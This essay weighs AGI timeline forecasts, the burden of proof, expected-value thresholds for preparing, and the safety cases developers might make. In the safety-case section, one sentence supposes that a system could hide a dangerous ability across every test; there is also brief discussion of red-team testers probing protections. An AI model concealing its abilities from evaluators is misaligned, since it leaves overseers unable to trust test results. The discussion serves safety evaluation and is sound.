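In February 2026 a team from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School published a preprint arguing that METR's time horizon was following an S-curve and was about to level off. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, and these stayed on the exponential trend.

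It is very hard to predict a plateau by fitting a curve to early data. A common formula for an S-curve is

$$h(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *m* is the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. Long before *m*, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost exactly the exponential *Le*<sup>*k*(*t*−*m*)</sup>. Doubling the ceiling and moving *m* later by one doubling time then leaves this exponential unchanged, so early data can't tell the two ceilings apart. When a measure is at 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 1% below the exponential. METR's correction in March was far larger than that for some models, so a slight bend in the last few points could easily be noise.

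*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the preprint to older mistakes of the same kind. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling, and year after year energy forecasters expected solar power's growth to level off. Neither group had good evidence that the trend was ending then. A skeptic who sees a plateau in the latest AI data should explain how this fit differs from those earlier forecasts. Naam's data are at least a different sort of evidence, because they come from measuring other work, not from refitting the same curve.

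### What weakens all these records

People choose which forecasts to remember. Alexander's examples are all of forecasters who expected a trend to end sooner than it did. Some forecasts in the 2022 tournament made the opposite error. Its experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

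In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews regrets doubting acquaintances who staked their careers on AI years ago and were proved right about its importance. Their success is evidence that AI would be a big deal, but not much evidence about when anything would happen. He was also bound to think of people who turned out to be right, since those who staked their careers on a technology that failed are less likely to come to mind.

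Forecasters who predict benchmarks well may not be good at predicting when AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress toward human-level AI. Faster benchmark progress therefore needn't change his date much. The experts who underestimated METR's time horizon gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Those who based their dates on slow benchmark progress should move them earlier. Those who reason like Erdil have less need to, but they should say what result would change their minds.

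The wording of a survey question can also change the answer by decades. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For a question about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. If AGI arrives in 2060, someone could cite the 2047 date to show that experts were too optimistic, or the 2116 date to show that they were far too pessimistic.

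Even the people running a survey can misread its results. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened. A respondent who expects that share to be 30% answers 30% whether they are barely confident or nearly certain, so the answers are not probabilities of rapid progress.

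### Forecasts that could settle more

Better evidence would come from forecasts registered in advance, on the same questions, with the method named. Most old long-range forecasts don't meet this standard. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* found that it was hard to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to be judged for accuracy.

The annual State of AI Report publishes and grades its own predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. This is more honest than most commentary, but a 48% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each prediction seemed at the time, because it would be impressive for long shots and poor for safe bets. The rate would mean more if we also had probabilities for the same 69 events from skeptics, superforecasters and a simple trend formula.

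Telling two methods apart also takes many questions. Suppose one method gives every event on a list a 60% chance and another gives each 40%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favor of the first method by 1.5, and each that doesn't happen divides them by 1.5. If 60% of the events happen, then for every five questions, three events happen and two don't, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 overall. Reaching a Bayes factor of 20 takes about 37 independent questions, far more than the ledger's five settled predictions, and questions about AI are rarely independent.

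The questions should include the steps on which the two sides disagree. METR (2025) described a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how that would affect society, if AI systems achieved certain test results. Conditional forecasts like these show whether two people disagree about how AI systems will score or about what the scores would mean.

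Kokotajlo's latest forecast is specific enough to test. In August 2026 he estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to about 20 times normal speed. At that rate, the gain would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. Programmers should be working at three times normal speed in January 2027 and five times in June.

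Before June 2027, both sides would have to agree on how to measure the speed, because current estimates range from 1.04 times normal in a METR study to 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. They would also need a rule for delays. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival won't show that the forecast was wrong if governments slow development down. But if nothing slows it down and an agreed measure still shows about twice normal speed in June 2027, Kokotajlo will need to explain why. Anyone who expected the gains to stall will need to do the same if the measure shows five times normal speed.

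## When the burden depends on the cost of being wrong

A government deciding now whether to prepare for AGI has to choose on the evidence it has, before it knows whose forecasts will turn out best. One long-standing view is that the amount of evidence it needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. As with Dare and Kingsbury's ladder, someone who warns of a disaster may need less evidence than someone who says nothing will happen.

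### Inductive risk

*Inductive risk* is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't manage this risk without making ethical judgments. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A chemist needs much stronger evidence to declare that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than an inspector needs to declare that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

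The philosopher Heather Douglas took up the argument in 2000 with the example of research on the chemical dioxin, which Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) discuss in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* Toxicologists who test whether dioxin causes cancer in animals have to choose how often they are willing to report an effect that isn't there. Suppose a study with a 5% rate of false alarms would miss a real effect 20% of the time. If the toxicologists cut false alarms to 1% without using more animals, they would miss it about 44% of the time. False alarms cost industry money through needless regulation, while missed effects damage public health. Douglas thinks scientists should weigh these harms and set the burden of proof accordingly.

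Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses, since they can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already considered this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the harm a mistake would cause should change the number. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 but reports 15%, because being caught unprepared would be terrible. A government that reads the forecast will count that harm a second time when it decides what to do.

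Other critics, such as Isaac Levi, separate accepting a claim as true from acting on it. Uygun Tunç and Tunç add that scientists who let social values set the standard of evidence risk wishful thinking and may settle debates too early. They compare Douglas's position to *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that whether someone knows a fact depends partly on what is at stake. On this view, a traveler with the same evidence might know that the last train leaves at eleven if a taxi home would be cheap, but not know it if missing the train would mean missing an operation. Even on this view, the higher stakes give the traveler no reason to change the probability that the train leaves at eleven.

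So the critics seem right about forecasts that people give as probabilities, because the consequences of an event are not evidence about whether it will happen. Rudner's argument is much stronger where somebody has to answer yes or no. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its models for dangerous capabilities and adds protections if a model has them. The company has to choose a test score at which the protections start. If it sets the score too low, it will restrict harmless models, and if it sets the score too high, a dangerous model may not get the protections. Better statistics can reduce both errors, but the company still has to decide which one is worse.

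### The probability at which it pays to prepare

The threshold for action is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *p* be the probability of an event, *C* the cost of preparing for it, and *L* the loss that the preparation would avert if the event happened. Preparing averts a loss of *pL* on average, so it is worthwhile if

$$pL>C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

If preparing costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 2%. In 2021, Davidson estimated an 8% chance that AGI would arrive by 2036. At that probability, preparing averts an average loss of 4, four times what it costs. A government could therefore prepare and still think that AGI will probably not arrive by 2036, just as people insure their homes without believing that they will burn down.

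In the formula, *L* is only the loss that the measure would prevent. If a disaster would cost 100 and the measure would prevent half of the damage, *L* is 50. If it would prevent only a twentieth, *L* is 5 and the threshold rises to 20%.

Costlier measures also need a higher probability to be worth taking. The table below assumes that each measure would avert a loss of 50, and starts from Davidson's updated estimate of a 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036.

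| Cost of the measure | Probability needed | Bayes factor needed from 4.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | none |
| 5 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 20% | 5.2 |
| 25 | 50% | 21 |

For the cheapest measure, the prior is above the threshold, so a skeptic who opposes it because AGI is unlikely would need evidence with a Bayes factor of at least 2.4 against AGI by 2036. For the most expensive measure, people who favor acting need evidence with a Bayes factor of 21 for AGI by 2036. Two people can therefore agree on the forecast and still disagree about who has the burden of proof, because one is thinking of hiring some inspectors and the other of halting data center construction.

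### Arguments that start from a small probability

Chappell's basic argument for AI safety relies on a low threshold of this kind. He argues that people will eventually build artificial superintelligence, since nothing makes it impossible in principle and we shouldn't assume that politics will prevent it. He adds that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, so anyone reasonably uncertain should give it at least a 1% chance within five years. He also argues that we can't be confident humanity would long survive superintelligence, and that we shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of losing control of our future. He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

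This conclusion is modest, because Chappell is arguing only against people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. He doesn't say how much to spend on precautions. That also depends on the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone and the chance that the precautions would help. Suppose superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving, that it would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a program of precautions would remove one hundredth of this danger. The program would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 80,000 lives in expectation. If each life is valued at $1 million, far less than the figure American regulators use, the program would be worth up to $80 billion.

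One commenter on Chappell's post guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was only one in ten million. If that is right, a program that removed one hundredth of the risk would be equivalent to saving 8 lives and worth $8 million. The commenter supported some precautions but didn't consider them urgent. Chappell had asked whether people who dismiss AI risk think the probability is negligible or think we may ignore it even if it isn't. This commenter clearly thinks it is negligible, since the guess is 10,000 times lower than the probability in the illustration. The commenter knew of no quantitative model that gave a higher risk, but cited none that supported one in ten million.

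The commenter fergusq, whose prior for superintelligence was well under 1% a decade, also argued that safety work would be a poor use of charitable money even if the probability were 1%, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, and companies, universities and governments already take the problem seriously. In terms of the formula, fergusq thinks *L* is close to zero. This is a good kind of objection, because no forecast can justify a measure that doesn't work. It is less convincing against measures that developers can try on existing systems, such as monitoring how people use them.

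#### The mayor and the volcano

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as if it won't erupt, because the experts consider no eruption credible too. Ord fears that government ministers will treat uncertainty about AI the same way and plan only for the timeline they prefer. He gives the same 20% chance to transformative AI within five years.

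The mayor is wrong to ignore one outcome just because the forecast leaves both open. A 20% chance is certainly reason enough to plan evacuation routes, but moving everybody away for a year would need a much better reason. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe moved about 70,000 people away from the volcano La Soufrière for months, and the large eruption they feared never came. In 1985 officials in Colombia failed to evacuate the town of Armero before Nevado del Ruiz erupted, and more than 20,000 people died.

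Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to go away. He thinks we are unlikely to know when transformative AI will arrive until it is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible. This assumption matters because waiting can be better if good evidence is coming. For the measure that costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, suppose the 8% chance of the event is spread evenly over ten years. Waiting one year then carries a 0.8% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 0.4. If the government will learn for certain during that year whether the event is coming, and will still have time to prepare, it will have to pay for the measure only 7.2% of the time. The total expected cost of waiting is then about 0.47, less than half the cost of preparing now. If the government will learn nothing during the year, waiting adds 0.4 in expected loss and it will almost certainly still have to pay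 for the measure.

People who want to delay should say what evidence they are waiting for and why it will come in time. Some measures take years to work, so even decisive evidence may come too late for them to help.

#### Google DeepMind's plans for short notice

Shah and colleagues apply similar reasoning in their safety plan. They are highly uncertain about timelines but find it "plausible" that AI systems will match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks by 2030. They give no probability for this date. To support the claim that many timelines are plausible, they cite widely varying forecasts, including Davidson's 8%, and the poor record of technology predictions.

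They conclude from this that a developer needs an "anytime" approach to safety, made up of measures it can put in place quickly if necessary, such as monitoring a model for signs of misuse and allowing only approved users to access dangerous capabilities. They concentrate on methods that fit how companies already build AI. Some alternatives might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they would be ready in time.

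"Plausible by 2030" is a weak claim, and it doesn't need strong evidence if it is only used to justify keeping such measures ready. The claim would not justify abandoning the slower research, which may be worth more if AGI takes thirty years. Shah and colleagues leave that research out of their plan but don't say nobody should do it.

They also recognize what they call an *evidence dilemma*, in which developers have to prepare for severe harm before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause it, because they can't wait for the harm to happen. But they give priority to risks for which they can foresee how the necessary capabilities might arise, and leave more speculative ones, including new risks from superintelligence, to later work. So they too require some evidence before they act, although much less than they would need to predict that the harm will happen.

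### The costs of false alarms

If a mayor acts on every warning of an event that has a 2% chance of happening, 49 out of 50 warnings will be false alarms. This can be a sensible policy when the response takes as little effort as a fire drill. But false alarms may also make people less willing to listen the next time, which is another drawback of preparing.

Suppose the measure costs 1 and averts a loss of 50, as before, but a false alarm also does damage worth 2 to the credibility of future warnings. The threshold rises from 2% to about 5.8%, so an 8% forecast would still justify the measure, but a 4.6% forecast would not. Ord worries about this kind of damage and expects people who warned about AI to lose credibility when 2027 passes, because many readers took the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. Preparing quietly would avoid much of this damage, but some measures require public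 support.

People can also overreact to short timelines in their personal plans. Ord thinks most governments and academics do too little to prepare for early transformative AI, but that some people who already work on AI safety may be betting on its early arrival instead of hedging against it. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. On his forecast, there is a 20% chance that this would be too late, so the book keeps 80% of its original value. Leaving aside the extra value of doing safety work early, the writer should switch to a quicker project only if it would be worth more than 80% of the book's original value. When he includes that extra value, Ord guesses that someone's best option will still be the best about half the time if it takes five to ten years to have an effect.

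Other mistakes could do much more harm. A ban on developing more capable AI might delay medical research and economic growth for years, even though the systems it prevented would never have become dangerous. Some measures could make things worse even if the forecast is right. For example, a government convinced that AGI is near might race to build it before a rival does, and take less care. If a measure increases the danger, a higher probability of AGI is a reason against it, so people who propose drastic action have to show both that AGI may come soon and that the action would help.

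#### What else the money could do

Money and attention devoted to AI are not available for other problems. Suppose a measure against AI would avert a loss of 50 if AGI arrives, and the same money would avert an expected loss of 5 if used to prevent nuclear war. The AI measure is the better choice only if AGI has more than a 10% chance of arriving. At 8%, it would avert an expected loss of 4, which makes it better than doing nothing but worse than using the money to prevent nuclear war.

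Some critics say that talk of human extinction already draws attention away from present harms such as misinformation, invasions of privacy and biased algorithms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out this *Distraction Argument* in premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate while calling for self-regulation, allows companies to frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future systems. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms AI causes today.

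Swoboda and colleagues find that the critics have not established the causal links they claim. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both that growth and the worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future problems. Academics and politicians joined technology executives in signing a well-known public statement about the risk of extinction.

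This is a good reply to the claim that public debate as a whole has suffered, but it doesn't help a foundation with a fixed budget. If the foundation spends more on AI, it has to cut something else, so it must compare the two uses of its money whether or not there is evidence that people are easily distracted.

#### Stakes large enough to excuse any forecast

If *L* is large enough, almost any probability exceeds the threshold. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Yampolskiy considers skeptics who give superintelligence a tiny but nonzero chance of ever existing. He remarks that if even the tiniest probability "is multiplied by the infinite value of the Universe", the calculation seems to go against them.

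With an infinite loss, the threshold is zero, so nobody would need any evidence beyond showing that the event is possible. The same calculation would then support opposite policies. Someone could argue that we must build superintelligence as fast as possible because there is a tiny chance that only it can save us from some other disaster. Both policies would have an infinite expected benefit, so we couldn't use the calculation to choose between them.

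Very large finite stakes cause a similar problem. If a loss is a trillion times as bad as the precaution that would avert it, the threshold for acting is a probability of one in a trillion. Nobody can judge whether the probability of AGI arriving this year is one in a billion or one in a quadrillion, yet the decision would depend on which it is. Yarrow Bouchard raised a related worry in the discussion of Chappell's post, noting that 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including many scientists and philosophers, and that the stakes would be very large if it were true. Bouchard asked whether we should therefore give it more than a 1% chance.

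David Mathers argued that AGI breaks no known law of nature. He also replied that leading companies were trying to build it and that investors were giving them enormous sums. In his view, few investors would risk so much on a 1 in 1,000 chance. fergusq answered that the companies have strong reasons to exaggerate and that many investors don't understand the technology. Investment also has the same weakness as evidence that revenue has, because models can be very valuable without being AGI, as Mathers conceded elsewhere.

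Still, this was the right thing to argue about. A person who asks for action because the stakes are high should justify the probability without appealing to the stakes. The illustration based on Chappell's argument passes this test if there is a good case for 1%, because it counts only people who are alive today and needs no infinite value. If a case for action fails when the loss is limited to 8 billion lives, it probably relies on a probability that nobody can estimate.

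### Showing that AI is coming and showing that it is safe

Most of the argument so far concerns whether advanced AI will arrive soon. Whether a particular system is safe is a different question, but people often merge the two burdens of proof. Yampolskiy argues that developers, like the makers of any other product, must show that their technology is safe when they release it and for as long as it operates, and that safety researchers don't have to prove it may be dangerous. He adds that the "actual time to human level AI is irrelevant", because making such an AI safe will always take longer than building it.

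His reason is too strong. He gives no evidence that safety always takes longer, and the date affects what to do now. If making AGI safe will take 30 years and AGI is 60 years away, the work could start later and still finish in time. If AGI is ten years away, the work has to start now and still would not finish in time, so developers would have to delay AGI.

However, the date is irrelevant to one kind of rule. Suppose a government requires any developer of a system with certain dangerous capabilities to show that it is safe before releasing it. If nobody builds such a system, nobody has to pay to comply. The cost *C* and the benefit *L* both arise only with probability *p*, so the rule is worthwhile if *pL* > *pC*, which simplifies to *L* > *C*. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 and someone who gives it 90% can therefore support the same rule. They may still disagree about anything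 the government has to pay for in advance, such as training inspectors, and about whether the rule would catch harmless systems by mistake.

Proof that AGI will arrive in 2028 would not show that it will be dangerous, and a developer's failure to show that a system is safe is no reason to think AGI will come sooner. Arguing that AGI is decades away doesn't excuse a company from safety tests, because a system well short of AGI might still help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. But if a skeptic is right that current systems lack some dangerous ability, developers should find it easier to show that those systems are safe in that respect.

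There are good reasons for developers to bear the burden of showing that a system is safe, since they have the best access to it and profit from its release. But Yampolskiy sets the standard so high that they might never meet it. He compares the task to proving that a particular pit bull is safe around everyone, which he considers impractical, and thinks proof would be harder still for an AI more capable than people. If nothing short of proof is enough, the burden amounts to a permanent ban. He suggests a temporary moratorium on AGI research, but a permanent ban would need its own justification, including an account of what would be lost.

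Shah and colleagues describe a burden of proof that developers could meet, at least for misuse. They propose *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. In one kind, the developer argues that the system lacks the ability to cause severe harm because it failed tests of that ability. In another, the developer argues that the protections are strong enough because expert testers tried to get around them and couldn't cause severe harm. Real attackers might put in more effort than the testers, so the developer can compensate by telling the testers exactly how the protections work.

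How strong a safety case has to be also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If releasing a system would bring a benefit of 1 but do harm of 1,000 if it proved dangerous, the probability that it is dangerous has to be below 0.1%. A 92% chance that the system is safe would therefore be far too low to justify releasing it, even though an 8% chance of AGI can be more than enough to justify preparing for it. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance that its system is dangerous and has a test that passes every safe system and catches nine in ten dangerous ones. One pass lowers the chance to 1.1%, two independent passes to 0.11%, and a third to about 0.01%, so the developer would need three independent tests to get below 0.1%. In practice the tests may not be independent, because a system that hides an ability in one test could hide it in all of them.

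## What different audiences are owed

Unlike developers, who have to satisfy whoever can stop a release, forecasters choose their own audience. Suppose a researcher thinks that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within five years, by October 2031. She could keep this to herself, defend it at a workshop, put it in a grant application, give it to a senator or post it online. Her evidence would be the same each time, but her listeners could fairly ask her for different things, because they would differ in what they already accept, what they can check and what they have to decide.

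### The forecaster's own belief

A researcher who is only deciding what to believe needs good enough evidence but doesn't have to show it to anyone. Davidson's calendar-year prior, updated to 2026, gives AGI a 1.3% chance of arriving in the next five years. If she starts there, she needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 25 to reach 25%. If she can't find evidence that strong, she should lower her forecast, even if nobody would challenge it.

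She should also know how much of the figure comes from other people. One participant in an online discussion of timelines had asked people what their own reasoning implied and what they believed after considering others' views. Their own reasoning gave notably earlier dates. The participant called this weak evidence, but it suggests that deferring to others can make forecasts later as well as earlier. Suppose the researcher's own reasoning gives 40%, and she lowers it to 25% out of respect for skeptics. If she then learns that most of those skeptics were deferring to one another, she should move back toward 40%.

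Her forecast also commits her to lowering her probability for October 2031 if AGI hasn't arrived by October 2027. If she spreads the 25% evenly, at 5 percentage points a year, it should fall to 20/95, or 21%. She can still say "25% within five years", now meaning October 2032, but only if she had originally given the sixth year about 4%. Otherwise she has moved the date without a reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, mentions evidence that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks them. The evidence comes from a small set of predictions, but anyone whose date keeps moving should check for this habit.

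### Fellow specialists

Other AI forecasters can check the researcher's model line by line, and they already accept many of her assumptions, such as that AGI is possible. Whether they expect her to argue her case first depends on how far her forecast is from theirs. The table compares four starting points, with the figures for Ord and Kokotajlo taken from Ord's Forethought essay.

| Starting view | Chance within about five years | Bayes factor needed to reach 25% |
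|---|---|---|
| A skeptical physicist (invented) | 1% | 33 |
| Davidson's updated prior | 1.3% | 25 |
| Ord | 20% | 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo | about 50% | 3, against early AGI |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Ord is forecasting transformative AI and Kokotajlo is forecasting AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Still, Ord would hardly ask the researcher to justify her figure, while Kokotajlo might ask why it was so low. A commenter on Toner's post said that computational physicists had laughed at the idea of AI replacing them soon, and those physicists would presumably expect a long explanation from her.

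Specialists have also argued about what to call the default. In an online exchange from a few years ago, one participant objected to calling 20 years or more a "long" timeline for AGI, because the label made a radical position sound like the consensus. At the time, the most comprehensive report put the median about 35 years away, and surveys of AI researchers gave later dates still. The other participant, who expected AGI sooner, replied that if people could call that view short, they could call 20 years long. This participant thought the people worth listening to had medians between 2 and 40 years away, and that a forecast of 50 years or more was "pretty silly". The first participant asked who counted as an expert on timelines, and why. They agreed to give each other numbers instead of using "short" and "long".

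#### Whether a local consensus shifts the burden

A group with limited time will usually put the burden of explaining first on the person who disagrees with its consensus. The consensus changes how much evidence a claim needs only if the agreement is itself evidence, and agreement adds little when people copied their views from one another.

The participant who objected to the label was worried about this. There were almost no solid public defenses of the shorter timelines, so people might have been adopting them because others seemed to hold them. The other participant thought copying was more likely to make timelines too long, because early dates carried more stigma. People who expected AGI within 15 years also often kept quiet or were evasive about their arguments, for fear of spreading dangerous information. This may explain why the arguments weren't public, but people who withhold their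 arguments can't fairly demand that others refute them.

The physicists' laughter would put social pressure on the researcher without giving her a reason to change her forecast. She would have a reason if a physicist named a part of the work that AI couldn't do and explained why.

Specialists can fairly ask for her position on the questions that divide them. Sarma and colleagues identify three: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, how quickly AGI would change the economy, and how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. Her forecast depends mainly on the first. The review suggests watching whether systems that cost $10 billion or more to train do well on truly unfamiliar tasks. She should say what result would lower her 25% estimate, and skeptics should say what result would raise theirs. If nobody changes their mind, each side can publish its probabilities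 and wait, since a workshop doesn't have to act on the answer.

### What can stand in for checking the argument

Most funders, officials and members of the public can't check a model of AI progress themselves, so they have to judge it partly by signs that someone else could have found its mistakes.

The obvious sign of a reliable forecaster is a track record, but nobody has one for AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions that found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures. The review found no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Skeptics have records to examine too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Theodore Modis, who says he has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history. In 2005 he expected internet use to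 level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising. Modis had said the forecast was only notional.

Independent review can partly make up for a missing track record. According to Sarma and colleagues, influential models of AI timelines usually come from one person or team, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or checked the code for errors. A listener who can't check a model can still ask whether anyone else has, who chose the reviewers, and whether their objections are public.

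Forecasters can also help by stating their main assumptions first. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's work, critics complained that the assumptions that largely determined the result appeared only in appendices. One worried that readers would see pages of numbers, feel unable to argue with them and be convinced. A member of the project sympathized but denied that the model assumed AI would improve itself explosively. In a substantial share of the simulations, no such explosion occurred, and the model gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2100. Readers could have judged this more easily if it had been explained at the beginning.

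Suppose the researcher says at the start that she gives current methods a 50% chance of being enough for AGI. If they are, she thinks AGI has a 45% chance of arriving within five years, and if they aren't, 5%. Her forecast is then

$$0.5\times 0.45+0.5\times 0.05=0.25$$

A reader may trust the rest of her reasoning but have heard good arguments that current methods are very unlikely to be enough. That reader can replace the 50% with 10% and get 9%, and can see how much depends on that one assumption without understanding the technology.

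#### Forecasts by AI companies

The head of an AI company who says AGI is near gains money and staff if people believe it. But they have also seen unreleased models and records of how much of the company's research AI already does. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, compares relying only on people who build AI to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. People who build a technology have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting is a different activity from building.

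The more likely a company would be to make such a forecast even if it were false, the less the forecast should count. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 10% chance within five years. If the chief executive would predict it 90% of the time when it was coming and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the prediction has a Bayes factor of 1.5 and raises the listener's 10% to about 14%. Suppose instead that the company lets an independent evaluator examine its internal records. If results as strong as the evaluator's would turn up 60% of the time when AGI was coming and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the Bayes factor is 6 and the 10% rises to 40%. The company's private evidence can therefore count for far more than its forecast, but only if the company lets someone else examine it.

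Companies don't always gain by exaggerating. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may be reluctant to report how much of their research AI does, partly because they fear regulation. Comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells regulators is therefore worthwhile.

Sincere insiders can also be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have changed since, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones, but it is a good reason to ask for measurements as well as impressions.

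Disclosing an interest lets listeners allow for it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The score may have been honestly obtained, but anyone who assumed the test was independent would have given it too much weight.

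### Funders

A foundation will spend its money elsewhere unless the researcher convinces it to fund her, so she has to make her case first. But it can fund her without accepting her 25%, as long as it thinks her project is a better use of the money than the alternatives at whatever probability it believes after checking her reasoning. It can also pay experts to do the checking.

Karnofsky faced this problem at Open Philanthropy. He writes that his claims about AI concern topics that "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them". The questions involve AI, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy, and no job or credential covers them all. He thinks forecasting AI is more like predicting an election or trading shares than like most academic research, so it isn't obvious where such a field would belong.

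Karnofsky and his colleagues first took the main arguments to AI researchers and economists, but couldn't state them precisely enough for anyone to have a fair chance of refuting them. Open Philanthropy then produced detailed reports and commissioned outside reviews of several. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's *Bio Anchors*, economists reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, and specialists in probability and uncertainty reviewed Davidson's priors. Roodman's model of economic history and Muehlhauser's study of past forecasts had no such review. Some reviewers disagreed significantly, but Karnofsky found no case where a report contradicted a clear expert consensus. He also told his readers that he helped run Open Philanthropy, which was behind many of the reports.

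Few funders would do this much, and publishing the reviews let readers see the objections. But Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews of its own work. And if no field of experts exists, a report may have no consensus to contradict, so not contradicting one is weak support.

#### Whether skeptics may wait for a field

Karnofsky sympathizes with skeptics who find the discussion small, homogeneous and insular. He imagines one saying, "call me back when there's a mature field", meaning one with hundreds or thousands of experts who criticize one another and reach a consensus like the one on climate change. He gives three reasons not to wait.

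His first is that there may not be time. If greenhouse gas emissions had started rising only recently and climate science didn't exist, it would be a mistake to wait decades for the field to form before cutting emissions. The second is that an idea attracts serious critics only once people take it seriously, so promoting it may be the best way to find its flaws. The third is that people who always insist on a consensus will never be among the first to act on something important.

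The second reason is the least convincing, because promoting an idea also attracts supporters, including some whose careers come to depend on it. A funder that wants criticism can pay for it directly. The third reason is true, but people who promote false ideas can say it too. The first is a good reply to a funder, because delay has a downside. Karnofsky wrote in 2021, and five years later Sarma and colleagues still found few independent models and modelers, so anyone who decided in 2021 to wait for a mature field is still waiting. The researcher forecasts a 25% chance that AGI will arrive during another five years of waiting.

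Even a large field might not give skeptics the independent judgment they want, because people who think AGI is a fantasy are unlikely to spend their careers forecasting it. Fisher and Severini point to this problem in expert surveys Nick Bostrom used to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. In the more recent survey, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences its creators had run.

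A skeptic who can't assess the arguments can fairly withhold belief until better experts exist. A funder can withhold belief too, but one who spends nothing in the meantime is betting that nothing important will happen first. One sensible response is to fund the scrutiny the forecast still lacks, including work by people who expect it to be wrong.

### Policymakers

Anyone who wants a government to act should expect to make their case first, and to explain what the action would achieve. But a government, unlike the other audiences, can make companies produce evidence. A law could require them to report how much of their research AI does, so officials wouldn't have to rely on a chief executive's forecast. If lawmakers aren't convinced, existing law stays in force, and companies will keep building more capable systems where it allows them to.

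Fisher and Severini say that political leaders have often deferred to AI experts, partly because any regulation needs the companies' cooperation and partly because most people don't understand the technology well. In 2023, for example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres treated a public statement about extinction risk as the experts' shared assessment, although they were deeply divided. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is largely about history and technological change, and that governments should also consult historians, philosophers and political theorists.

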